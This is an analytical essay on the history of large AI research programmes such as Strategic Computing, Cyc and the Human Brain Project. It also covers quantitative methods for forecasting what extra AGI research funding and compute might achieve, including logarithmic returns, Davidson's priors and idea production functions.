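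Roland and Shiman report the view that DART, software that planned military logistics in the 1991 Gulf War, justified by itself everything the programme had spent on AI. Gwern cites a stronger claim from Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, that DART had repaid thirty years of the agency's AI funding within months. Reis was not a neutral judge, and the saving depends on how well the army would have moved its supplies without DART, which nobody knows. Even so, a single useful program can plausibly recover a large research budget when the customer is fighting a war.

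### Cyc and the Human Brain Project

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 at MCC, the consortium formed to compete with Japan. He thought expert systems failed because they lacked common sense. A program for diagnosing skin diseases, for instance, might diagnose a rusty car with measles. Lenat planned to have people enter everyday knowledge by hand, fact by fact, until the system could read ordinary text and learn the rest by itself.

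In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By the time he died in 2023, the project had used roughly 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and the system held about 30 million assertions. It had taken nearly six times the labour he forecast and held 120 times the entries, though the comparison is rough because an assertion can be much simpler than a rule. His staff worked faster than he had assumed, adding about 15,000 entries per person-year instead of 700. He underestimated how much knowledge the system would need, and perhaps no amount would have been enough. Cyc never reached the point of learning mostly by reading. Its main by-products were a company that sold the technology to businesses and government agencies, and a free version for other researchers.

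The Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million, roughly half what its planners first announced. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who initially led it, had said in 2009 that scientists could build a detailed artificial human brain within ten years. He believed they could assemble one in software from models of individual neurons, and that the simulation would help them understand disease and design new kinds of computers. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that criticised the project's narrow approach and its management and threatened a boycott. Markram lost control of the project the following year. His successors dropped the emphasis on simulating a whole brain and produced a detailed brain atlas, shared software and data, and experimental computers with circuits modelled on neurons.

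The programme to simulate a human brain was more neuroscience than AI, and it belongs with the other programmes only because a working simulation might have been an AGI. Nobody knew how to connect the parts, a problem Claude Shannon had pointed out fifty years earlier.

### Why they fell short

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing failed "for want of connection". They count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on it, and none lasted. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway all left within months of one another in 1985. Conway's job had been to reconcile the other two. Later managers rearranged the categories, abandoned plans halfway and cancelled products that researchers were still building components for.

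Coordination matters more when a product needs every part to work. If five technologies each have an independent 80 percent chance of being ready on time, all five will be ready only about a third of the time. Good managers can raise those odds by moving money to whichever part is late. But Roland and Shiman come close to withdrawing their own explanation at the end of their book. They write that a manager can integrate a system like Apollo's spacecraft because all the components already exist or are within reach. Strategic Computing needed components that nobody had invented, and they find it hard to see how it could have succeeded. Gwern agrees, and thinks the changes of manager did little harm because the AI plan was already doomed.

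Pressure for demonstrations did some damage too. In the 1980s, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Washington demanded that DARPA justify its work, and the agency responded by building things for the armed forces. Martin Marietta, the company building the Autonomous Land Vehicle, had to show progress by fixed dates and increasingly worked on whatever the next demonstration required. Its software treated the ground as flat, and its method of avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the engineers couldn't test the method even in a parking lot. The Fifth Generation project had a less obvious form of the same problem. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* argues that nobody can plan ten years of basic research in advance, with fixed phases, milestones and hardware, as the Japanese planners had tried to do.

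Speech recognition also had deadlines and tests but did better, so they can't be the whole explanation. DARPA had its speech researchers agree on how to measure performance, then compared their systems every year on the same material. Groups quickly copied whatever worked best. The National Research Council mentions the possible drawback that everyone converged on a few approaches. Researchers could still learn more from yearly error measurements than from a demonstration in which a vehicle had to reach the end of a particular road in front of visitors.

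The remaining explanations are that the hardware was too weak or that the methods were wrong. These have different implications for a funder, though people often conflate them. A programme with better judgement might have succeeded in the 1980s if the methods were wrong, but if the hardware was too weak, no programme could have, and waiting would have been cheaper.

The arrival of faster computers helps show whether earlier AI programmes were held back by their methods or their hardware. Gwern points out that the promised processors all arrived, followed by machines millions of times faster, but they did not rescue expert systems because the extra speed was no use to them. Self-driving vehicles did improve enormously, but with neural networks in place of the old vision software. Neural networks existed in the 1980s and did poorly. Gwern cites Geoffrey Hinton, one of their pioneers, who explained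 that computers were thousands of times too slow, datasets were thousands of times too small, and some details of the networks were wrong. So the method was probably the main problem for rule-based AI, while vision was held back by both method and hardware. DARPA would still have been disappointed if it had bet everything on neural networks in 1983.

Cyc supports this reading better than any of the government programmes, because it lacked most of their other handicaps. Lenat led it for almost forty years, with no government deadline for a finished machine and with access to ever faster computers, and his idea still didn't work. Cyc had little money, about $5 million a year on average, but it produced far more entries than planned, so a shortage of people to write them did not hold it back.

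### The evidence for sustained funding

American computing research as a whole has a very different record. Federal spending on computer science research grew from less than $10 million in 1960 to almost $1 billion in 1995. In *Funding a Revolution*, the National Research Council says this money played a large part in developing time-sharing, computer graphics, the internet and much else. Funders often got results they hadn't planned.

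The US Navy funded Project Whirlwind in the 1940s to get a flight simulator. The project cost far more than expected and never produced one, but its engineers built a digital computer that could respond in real time, and a new kind of memory that made this possible. When the navy lost interest, the air force used the machine as the basis of SAGE, a system to warn of Soviet bombers. SAGE was nearly obsolete by the time it entered service, because missiles had become the greater threat. The National Research Council still judges that the two projects repaid their costs many times over. The computer industry adopted the new memory, and a generation of engineers trained on the machines. One of them, Ken Olsen, later founded Digital Equipment Corporation, a major computer maker.

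Speech recognition took longer. In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to a system that could understand continuous speech. The manager in charge wanted it to handle 10,000 words from any speaker, but his advisers persuaded him to accept 1,000 words from a few speakers in a quiet room. Carnegie Mellon University's HARPY system came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. But nobody had settled the details of the test beforehand, and some DARPA managers thought the programme had failed. The agency ended it without the planned second phase.

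Two graduate students on that project, James and Janet Baker, gave the computer statistics on which words tend to follow which, while most of their colleagues gave it rules of English and information about the speaker. At IBM a few years later, the Bakers' program needed about an hour to decode one sentence. They founded their own company in 1982, won DARPA contracts from 1986 and in 1997 released a dictation program for personal computers with a 23,000-word vocabulary. Measured in 1976, the return on DARPA's $15 million would have looked very small.

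The National Research Council concludes that the returns on public investment in AI are "clearly enormous". But it gives no rate of return, and it says elsewhere in the same volume that the benefits of federal research are difficult, if not impossible, to measure. Knowledge is intangible, products can take decades to appear, and some results become useful only after progress in another field. The chapter on AI also relied partly on interviews with leaders of research centres built with federal money, who were unlikely to say the money had been wasted.

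A more basic difficulty is that history cannot show what directions computing might have taken without federal support, as the National Research Council admits. Some cases give a partial answer. IBM invented the relational database (which stores information in linked tables) but held it back because it threatened the company's existing products. Researchers at Berkeley then developed the idea with money from the National Science Foundation, and the competition pushed IBM to continue. This shows what IBM had been doing with the idea before public money arrived, but another company might have taken it up, since its inventor had published it. The personal computer is evidence against the need for public money, because companies did most of that work themselves.

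In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Bowen wonders what would have happened if DARPA's Strategic Computing programme had supported networking instead of AI. Bowen also notes that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding. This is a fair criticism of DARPA's choice but a poor argument for big budgets in general, because if the web needed so little money, a billion dollars might not have brought it much sooner.

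We also can't infer much about dedicated AGI programmes from these successes. They came from several agencies that funded many projects over fifty years and often disagreed about which ones to fund. DARPA and the navy's research office both declined to fund the Berkeley database, but the National Science Foundation funded it. In a single programme with a single plan, one refusal would probably have ended the project. *Funding a Revolution* is good evidence for supporting a whole field patiently, but much weaker evidence that a government can choose one goal and achieve it by funding it.

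### Four cases as a reference class

A reference class is a set of past cases that forecasters use to estimate how a new case will turn out. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on how the new programme's proponents describe it. Lenat had good reasons for every part of his estimate, and so did DARPA's planners for their plan. An outsider who asked only how often such plans had succeeded would have given those reasons less weight and made a more accurate forecast.

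Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Suppose every programme of this kind has the same chance *p* of reaching its stated goal, independently of the others. The chance that all four miss is (1 − *p*)^4. That stays above 5 percent until *p* exceeds about 53 percent, so four failures are compatible with a success rate of one in two. If only Strategic Computing and Cyc count, because only they aimed at something like general intelligence, that 53 percent limit rises to 78 percent.

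The cases aren't independent. Strategic Computing and MCC were both reactions to the Fifth Generation, and Cyc began at MCC. All three programmes relied heavily on explicit rules or logic, on the advice of people who read one another's work. That approach disappointed everywhere at the same time, so a forecaster has evidence of something closer to one failure than to three.

The sample is also skewed towards famous programmes. People remember the Fifth Generation and its collapse because Feigenbaum had made it seem so threatening. Hardly anyone cites Alvey or ESPRIT as evidence for or against funding AI, though both were part of the same race. Garvey complains that Western experts never held their own programmes to the standard they applied to Japan's, and quotes someone at a Strategic Computing conference who already considered that programme a success because "We've got the money". *Funding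 a Revolution* has the opposite bias. It set out to explain why American computing had flourished, so it mostly studied technologies that had done well.

None of these records includes a baseline showing what would have happened without the programme. The United States might have had parallel computers a few years later without Strategic Computing, or just as soon from other funders. By-products are particularly hard to credit to one programme. A forecaster who measures them early will miss most of them, as with speech recognition, but after twenty-five years a dozen other funders will have contributed to them.

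The most important difference from any programme of the 2020s is computing power. A machine running continuously at the speed DARPA promised, ten billion instructions a second, would carry out about 3 × 10^18 instructions in ten years. OpenAI used roughly 3 × 10^23 floating-point operations to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020, a hundred thousand times as many, and the largest training runs have grown a great deal since. Instructions and floating-point operations are not quite equivalent, but the difference is far too small to explain the gap. If weak hardware was a main cause of the earlier failures in vision and learning, those failures are poor evidence about programmes with adequate hardware.

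Differences within a programme may be more informative than the overall failure rate. Strategic Computing did best where its researchers could improve something that already worked. HARPY had recognised continuous speech in the 1970s, and MOSIS was already making chips. The programme did worst with the generic expert system, which had to do far more than any existing one. The National Research Council explains that MYCIN's developers had kept its rules separate from the code that applied them, and that a version without the rules became the basis for commercial products to which customers could add their own. Each of the resulting systems covered a narrow field, and no one knew how to build on them to make a single system that could serve a pilot, a driverless vehicle and an admiral.

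## Forecasting when nobody knows how hard the problem is

Nobody can derive a reliable success rate for AGI from a handful of past programmes, or list the remaining steps well enough to estimate their cost. Some forecasters instead assume that nobody knows how much work the problem needs, even to within a factor of ten, and ask what extra money could reasonably be expected to achieve.

### Equal odds for every tenfold range

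In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty, D, and that people solve it when their total effort reaches D. He has in mind one-off problems such as building an economical fusion reactor or a superintelligent machine, rather than hard problems whose cost is easy to estimate, such as giving every child a laptop. As a rough test, he counts a problem's difficulty as unknown if you would not give any tenfold range of effort more than a 30% chance of containing D.

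Someone who passes this test has beliefs about D that form a wide, low hump on a logarithmic scale of effort. Cotton-Barratt approximates this with a flat distribution, so that D is equally likely to lie in any tenfold range between a lower limit *a* and an upper limit *b*. He thinks this crude approximation is seldom wrong by much more than a factor of two in the middle of the range.

The chance that D lies below some level of effort *y* is the share of the box that *y* covers, or ln(*y*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*). Now suppose people have already spent effort *x* without success. That rules out every difficulty below *x* and leaves a smaller box, from *x* to *b*. The chance that a programme succeeds by raising total effort from *x* to *y* is therefore

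P = ln(*y*/*x*) / ln(*b*/*x*)

The lower limit has dropped out, so the forecaster needs only the effort so far, the effort after the programme and the upper bound.

If all effort so far counts as one unit and the upper bound is 10,000 units, a programme as large as all previous effort combined doubles the total and has a ln 2 / ln 10,000, or 7.5%, chance of solving the problem. A programme nine times as large raises the total tenfold and has a ln 10 / ln 10,000, or 25%, chance. With logarithmic returns, every doubling of the total adds the same amount to the chance of success, although each doubling takes twice as much effort as the one before.

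These figures leave out what other funders would do without the programme, so they are not yet returns. If other funders would have quadrupled total effort over the same period, the chance of success without the programme is ln 4 / ln 10,000, or 15.1%. A programme of one unit raises the total from four to five and the chance to 17.5%. Its return is 2.4 percentage points, about a third of the 7.5% it seemed to offer. This assumes that other funders spend the same with or without the programme. Cotton-Barratt (2014) makes the same assumption in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* but acknowledges that a programme may attract other funders or displace them.

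According to the same article, an extra dollar brings the solution forward by 1/R years, where R is annual spending in the year the solution would otherwise have come. A $10 billion programme brings it forward by about five weeks if the world would by then be spending $100 billion a year. Early money for a neglected problem therefore gains much more time than the same sum spent during a boom.

The upper bound is a guess, and the answer moves with it:

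| Upper bound *b* (effort so far = 1) | Chance from doubling total effort | Chance from a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 7.5% | 25% |
| 1 million | 5% | 17% |
| 100 million | 3.8% | 12.5% |

Multiplying the bound by a million divides the chance by only four, because the formula uses its logarithm. Cotton-Barratt relies on this, and his guesses need the help. In *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems*, he tries to say how much effort would give a 20% chance of stopping most of the ageing processes in cells. He thinks ten times the historical effort would be too little and 10,000 times more than enough, so he splits the difference at 300. Anywhere in that range, the estimated value of the research changes by no more than a factor of four. But a factor of four matters a great deal to a funder who is choosing between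 a 50% chance and a 12.5% chance. (Someone who sets the bound at 100 also fails Cotton-Barratt's test for ignorance, having given one tenfold range a 50% chance.)

Suppose the first tenfold rise fails. With a bound of 10,000, three tenfold ranges remain, so the next rise has a 33% chance of success. If that fails too, the one after has a 50% chance, and the last is certain to succeed. Each failure improves the odds for the next rise because the forecaster has assumed a solution by 10,000, and fewer ranges remain in which it could lie. The average chance per unit of money still falls, from 2.8% to 0.4%, because the second tenfold rise costs 90 units instead of nine.

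Cotton-Barratt corrects the false certainty by multiplying the result by the probability that a solution exists within the bound. If that probability starts at 50%, the first tenfold rise in effort has a 12.5% chance of success, and the second has about a 14% chance if the first fails. He also describes the Pareto distribution, which Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed for AGI. It has no upper bound and gives every tenfold rise the same chance of success, however many have failed. Whether a funder should be more hopeful about the next tenfold rise after a failure therefore depends on the shape of the curve at levels of effort that nobody has reached.

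All of this treats AGI as a single problem. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argues that whole research fields also have logarithmic returns, because their problems vary in difficulty by several factors of ten and researchers tend to solve the easier ones first. Exponentially growing budgets should then produce linear progress, roughly as with new drug approvals in the United States. He expects returns to be better than logarithmic early in a field and worse late. If AGI is a collection of such problems, a programme that falls short will still have solved some of them. If one discovery matters far more than the rest, Cotton-Barratt recommends using the single-problem formula instead.

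Knowing part of the cost also changes the curve. Suppose AGI needs an unknown discovery plus a predictable 1,000 units of construction and training. A programme that stops at 500 units can't succeed, even if its researchers make the discovery immediately.

### Counting trials since 1956

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) mostly avoids using an upper bound. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He then imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and who has since learned only how much effort went into AI research each year and whether anyone had built AGI. Davidson asks how likely this person should think it is that AGI will be built by 2036.

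He models the history as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. The simplest way to learn from failed trials is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures. With one trial a year and 64 failures by the end of 2020, the chance of success is 1/66 in 2021 and about 20% by 2036. But the same rule would have given researchers an even chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years.

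Davidson therefore chooses a more sensible starting value. If the first trial has a chance of 1/N, the next trial after *n* failures has a chance of 1/(N + *n*) in his standard version. The chance of success somewhere in the next *m* trials works out as

P = *m* / (N + *n* + *m* − 1)

His preferred N is 300, which gives 16 / (300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2%, by 2036. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2.

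Davidson bases his value of 300 for N on comparisons. He lists eleven ambitious scientific and technological efforts that succeeded, after a median of 75 years. Notable mathematical conjectures have been solved at a rate of about one in 170 a year. He calls these arguments fairly weak and accepts values of N from 100 to 1,000, which give answers from 9% down to 1.5%.

Throughout that range, decades of failure are a poor reason for thinking AGI is very unlikely to arrive soon. Sixty-four years of failure reduce the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, because someone who expected a hard problem isn't surprised to find it unsolved. A forecaster who gives AGI much less than a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 must have expected, before anyone started, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

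If a trial is a calendar year, funding has no effect on the forecast, because the years from 2021 to 2036 contain sixteen trials however much the world spends on AI. Davidson's other definitions count a trial each time the total of researcher-years so far grows by 1%, or each time the compute used for the largest training run grows by 1%. He uses percentages because inputs grow exponentially, so fixed units would put most of the probability into a period of about twenty years, and an ignorant forecaster has no grounds for picking out such a period. With percentages, the number of trials again grows with the logarithm of the input, so a doubling of either quantity always contains about 70 trials and a tenfold rise about 231.

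Davidson sets the chance per trial for researchers by assuming that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the historical rate for American research as a whole, would match the calendar-year results. He estimates that AI research has grown by about 11% a year. A year of AI research therefore contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in an ordinary field, which raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

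His method also implies a return on funding, though he doesn't calculate one. Suppose a programme doubles the researcher-years the world will have accumulated by 2036. That adds as many trials as about sixteen more years of research would in an ordinary field, and raises the chance of AGI by 2036 by about three percentage points, from 8% to about 11%.

For compute, Davidson compares a future in which the largest training run of 2036 costs $100 million with one in which it costs $100 billion. Averaged over four ways of setting the chance per trial, the probability of AGI is 11% in the cheaper future and 20% in the other. A thousand times the spending doesn't quite double the chance. Davidson's estimates by 2036 are:

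| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a later start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

He gives the three definitions equal weight, reserves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrives at 8% overall. His lowest and highest estimates are 1% and 18%.

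As Davidson points out, fast growth in the number of AI researchers is partly a sign that earlier research went well, and none of his definitions allow for this. The differences between rows are therefore not an estimate of what money achieves. A government that doubled the number of researchers by decree would not also get the good results that usually attract them.

### Start dates, bounds and missing evidence

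The last column of the table shows how much the start date can matter. There the count starts around 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, or later for compute. This discards most of the failures, and for researcher-years it raises the high estimate from 15% to 25%. One could also argue for starting in 5000 BC, since people have always tried to automate their work. With N at 100 and a trial every year, that cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 0.2%. Davidson replies that an ancient year contained far less technological progress than a modern one. When he weights the years accordingly, the millennia before 1956 amount to about 139 trials, and the chance rises back to 5%. The reply is convincing, but the choice between 1956 and 2000 is still a judgement call.

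Davidson's trials also have a long tail, so they don't suit a forecaster who knows an upper bound. For compute he therefore also tries the flat box, which runs from 10^21 FLOP to 10^41, about the size of the evolution anchor, with a 20% chance that AGI needs more. Each tenfold rise beyond the largest training run of 2020 then adds about 4.5 percentage points to the probability of AGI. The cheaper future gives a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 and the expensive one 28%. Lowering the top of the box to 10^31 alone would raise those figures to 34% and 64%. Using a logarithmic scale reduces the effect of errors in the bound, but here they could still lead to opposite conclusions about whether the spending is likely to work.

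The most serious omission is partial progress. Davidson's isolated observer can't tell whether researchers have solved almost everything or nothing. To show how much this could matter, Davidson supposes that AGI requires several independent achievements. Using Laplace's optimistic starting value for each, he finds a 20% chance of finishing by 2036 if one achievement remains after 64 years of trying, 4% if two remain and 0.8% if three remain. The independence is unrealistic, since it means that 997 successes out of a thousand wouldn't change the estimated chance of achieving the last three. But the number of remaining achievements plainly matters more than most of the inputs that Davidson adjusts.

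Cotton-Barratt partly defends ignoring such progress by arguing that one sub-problem may contain nearly all the difficulty, so solving the others may hardly help. Otherwise, both writers defend their figures as starting points. Davidson suggests choosing a number such as 5% and then asking whether the remaining evidence supports a higher or lower one. He also accepts that a starting point isn't worth calculating when the evidence it leaves out is good enough, as when predicting the release of an iPhone whose date has been announced.

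AI is still much less predictable than an announced iPhone, but the evidence has improved a good deal since 2021. By early 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The isolated observer would know only that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025. On Davidson's figures, he would lower his estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%, largely because five of the sixteen years had passed. A forecaster who grew more doubtful over those years would have been ignoring the best evidence available.

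The observer would at least learn how much compute had grown. In Davidson's lower-spending scenario, the largest training run grows about 2,000-fold between 2020 and 2036. At fourfold a year, the lower end of Epoch AI's estimate of the trend, that growth takes five and a half years. With the original flat box, each further tenfold rise would then carry about a 5% chance of AGI, and growth at the same pace would give a 13% chance over the four years to 2030. Correcting the inputs therefore makes the forecast considerably more optimistic, even without considering what the models can do.

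Even the question of whether AGI exists has become harder to answer. Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang have said that it does, and Davidson concedes that his inputs are too vague to reflect small changes in the definition. That vagueness was a minor weakness in 2021, because no system was close enough to AGI for the definition to matter.

Visible progress also undermines the logarithmic rule, because the rule applies only while the difficulty could lie almost anywhere. If today's results suggest that the next tenfold increase in effort will probably be enough to reach AGI, a programme that funds that increase has a much better chance of success than 25%. If they suggest that AGI needs something that more of the same work won't provide, the programme's chance is much lower.

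## How much progress extra research effort buys

The rule of logarithmic returns is meant for forecasters who know almost nothing about a problem. We have some data on the steady improvement of AI methods, and a forecaster can combine them with the idea production function from economics to estimate how much more efficient AI becomes when the amount of research doubles. That is closer to what a funder wants to know. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as research and on whether the money also buys computing power.

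### The idea production function

Let *A* stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that when *A* doubles, a model needs half as much training compute to reach the same ability. Let *I* stand for research input, which for the moment means the number of researchers. The idea production function is

growth rate of *A* = θ × *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ

where the growth rate is the proportional increase in *A* per year and θ is a constant that sets the units. The economist Charles Jones introduced this form in 1995 to study the productivity of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data.

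The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a team of fixed size improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the team's yearly percentage improvement.

The other exponent, λ, is the parallelisation penalty. If λ were 1, ten times as many researchers would make progress ten times as fast. At λ = 0.5, the immediate pace would rise only by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2, because some researchers would duplicate one another's work and others would have to wait for colleagues to finish.

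The two exponents combine into a single return. Suppose research input grows at a steady rate *g*_I and efficiency has settled into steady growth at *g*_A. The right-hand side of the equation must then stay constant, so the boost from extra researchers, λ × *g*_I, exactly offsets the drag from harder ideas, β × *g*_A. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = *g*_A / *g*_I

Each doubling of research input therefore multiplies efficiency by 2^*r* in the long run, which is about 1.3 at *r* = 0.4 and 2.3 at *r* = 1.2.

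Extra researchers need time to produce their full effect. (Solving the equation exactly shows that the increase in *A*^β over any period is proportional to the integral of *I*^λ over that period.) Suppose that research input and efficiency both triple every year at baseline, so that *r* is 1, and that λ is 0.5. A programme then raises research input to ten times the baseline and holds it at that multiple. In the first year efficiency rises 11-fold instead of threefold, which puts it 1.2 years ahead of the baseline. After three years the lead is 1.8 years. It never exceeds 2.1 years, because that is how long baseline input takes to grow tenfold.

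That ceiling depends on how fast the baseline grows and would be the same for any *r*. If research input grew by only 10% a year, a permanent tenfold increase could eventually be worth 24 years.

### Measured returns

The easiest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues did roughly this in 2020 for several industries and for the whole American economy. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports that their figure for the economy was about 0.32, and that Epoch got 0.25 when it repeated the calculation. At 0.32, doubling research effort raises productivity by about a quarter.

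Computer hardware is at the other extreme. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites Davidson's estimates that *r* is about 7 for hardware in general and about 5 for the graphics chips that run AI, but warns that both may be somewhat too high. At 7, each doubling of cumulative research spending halved the price of computation seven times, to less than a hundredth of what it had been. The values of *r* for hardware and for whole economies describe different scales, because the price of computation can fall a millionfold, while no economy's productivity has ever risen by nearly that much. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that chip designers are twenty times as good at research as everyone else. For AI software, the most useful comparisons are with other software.

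The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers estimate how much each update improves its play, and Epoch AI's researchers converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated *r* at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so values from about 0.5 to 1.1 are reasonable. Efficiency jumped in 2020 when the developers added a neural network, so even this record isn't smooth.

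The researchers had only one average rate of progress for each of computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solver. They measured input by counting the people who published relevant papers, then started from a wide range of plausible values for *r* and adjusted that range to fit the single data point. The central estimates were all above 1. But with so little data, the starting range strongly influences the answer, and Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result. For computer vision, the closest of the four to modern language models, Forethought reports a central value of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4.

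Counting authors is a poor measure of research input because ideas cross between fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which let a signal skip layers of a network and came from computer vision. Counting only language researchers leaves that work out, while counting all AI researchers includes many whose work had no bearing on language models. The choice affects *r* because dividing by faster input growth gives a lower return. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow measure of a new field, such as the number of people working on the leading chess engines, often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from so few people. Staff numbers at AI companies probably have this bias, since academic research grows more slowly and the companies use its results.

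Output is no easier to measure. Researchers can't observe efficiency directly, so they infer it from a model of how performance depends on compute. Most have only an average rate over several years, which doesn't show when progress sped up or slowed down. Economists have the same trouble with productivity. Erdil and colleagues compare two sources on China's productivity growth from 1978 to 2004. One puts it at 3.6% a year and the other at about zero, largely because their estimates of the country's output in 1978 differ.

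Erdil and colleagues found that measures of research input often explain the data no better than an equation in which λ is zero and research effort has no effect on the pace of progress. Researchers clearly contribute something, but the records are usually too short and too noisy to estimate λ. This is worrying because λ determines what a new programme achieves in its first few years.

A large programme would also fall well outside the conditions Jones designed the equation for, in which research input grows by a few percent a year. At λ = 0.5, it implies that a million times as many researchers would do a year's work in under nine hours, less time than many single experiments take. The equation sets no limit on how far people can divide up a problem, so it is most reliable for modest increases in effort.

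### Compute as a second input

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so research input has at least two parts, labour *L* and research compute *K*. Economists often combine them with the formula

*I* = [γ × *K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ sets the weight of compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a lack of compute. If σ is below 1 and either input is scarce, adding more of the other eventually stops helping. When σ is exactly 1, the formula reduces to *I* = *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ).

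In that middle case, γ equals the share of its research budget that a cost-conscious company spends on compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put γ near two thirds. Ten times the staff with the same chips would then raise research input by a factor of 2.2, and at λ = 0.5 the immediate pace of progress would rise by less than 50%. Ten times the staff and chips would raise the pace 3.2-fold.

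The same assumptions imply that a tenfold cut in compute would slow progress by 54%. Davidson and Houlden (2025) report in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that AI researchers interviewed for the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* guessed 40%. The figures are close enough to suggest that the middle case isn't wildly wrong, although the researchers were guessing about conditions they hadn't worked under.

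Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the companies raised compute per employee by a larger factor than the change in relative prices, then σ is above 1. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that researchers can replace compute fairly easily.

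Whitfill and Wu then considered that improving the largest models may require experiments close to them in size, which take more compute as the models grow. They replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

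Both answers come from the same fact, that the companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute and a shrinking share on people. A unit of compute was getting cheaper, and buyers who spend more of their budget on something that has become cheaper are substituting it for something else. But the price of a frontier experiment was rising faster than wages, and when buyers spend more of their budget on something that has become more expensive, they probably can't do without it.

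Choosing between the two versions would take better data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant for every company in every year, although they needed to observe changes in that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not affect σ. But if the ratio changed much over the decade, the second version's estimate of σ could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

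The truth may lie between them, because researchers can learn something about large models from small ones. Forethought notes, for example, that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But if the inputs are even slightly hard to substitute, a fixed stock of chips limits how fast progress can become. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a case in which σ, the elasticity of substitution, is about 0.83. In that case, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would raise the pace of software progress at most about 30-fold.

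A programme that adds people and chips together mostly avoids this ceiling, because doubling both inputs doubles *I* whatever the value of σ. In the version with frontier experiments, however, a programme that doubles both its research compute and the size of its largest training run can run no more frontier experiments than before. To run more, it would have to increase research compute faster than it enlarges its models.

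The most widely used estimate of *r* for AI is Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2, which applies to a scenario where AI takes over AI research while the stock of chips stays the same. They started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and doubled it, because a developer can use an efficiency gain to train a more capable model, and a more capable model does more research. They then raised the figure to 4 to include fine-tuning, prompting and other improvements made after the main training run. They cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get new, larger machines on which to make easy discoveries. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 to allow for software getting closer to its limits by 2030. They got their range of 0.4 to 3.6 by dividing and multiplying the median by three.

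Only the starting value comes from fitting the equation to data, and each later step is a judgement that another forecaster might make differently. Two of the three cuts account for fixed compute, so they don't apply to a programme that keeps buying chips. In Davidson and Houlden's central case, labour and compute each have an exponent of 0.5, so the 1.2 is the return to doubling labour alone. Doubling both inputs would bring 2.4 doublings of software, a 5.3-fold gain instead of a 2.3-fold one. Even that figure doesn't quite suit a funder who is hiring human scientists, because it counts a more capable model as a larger workforce of AI researchers.

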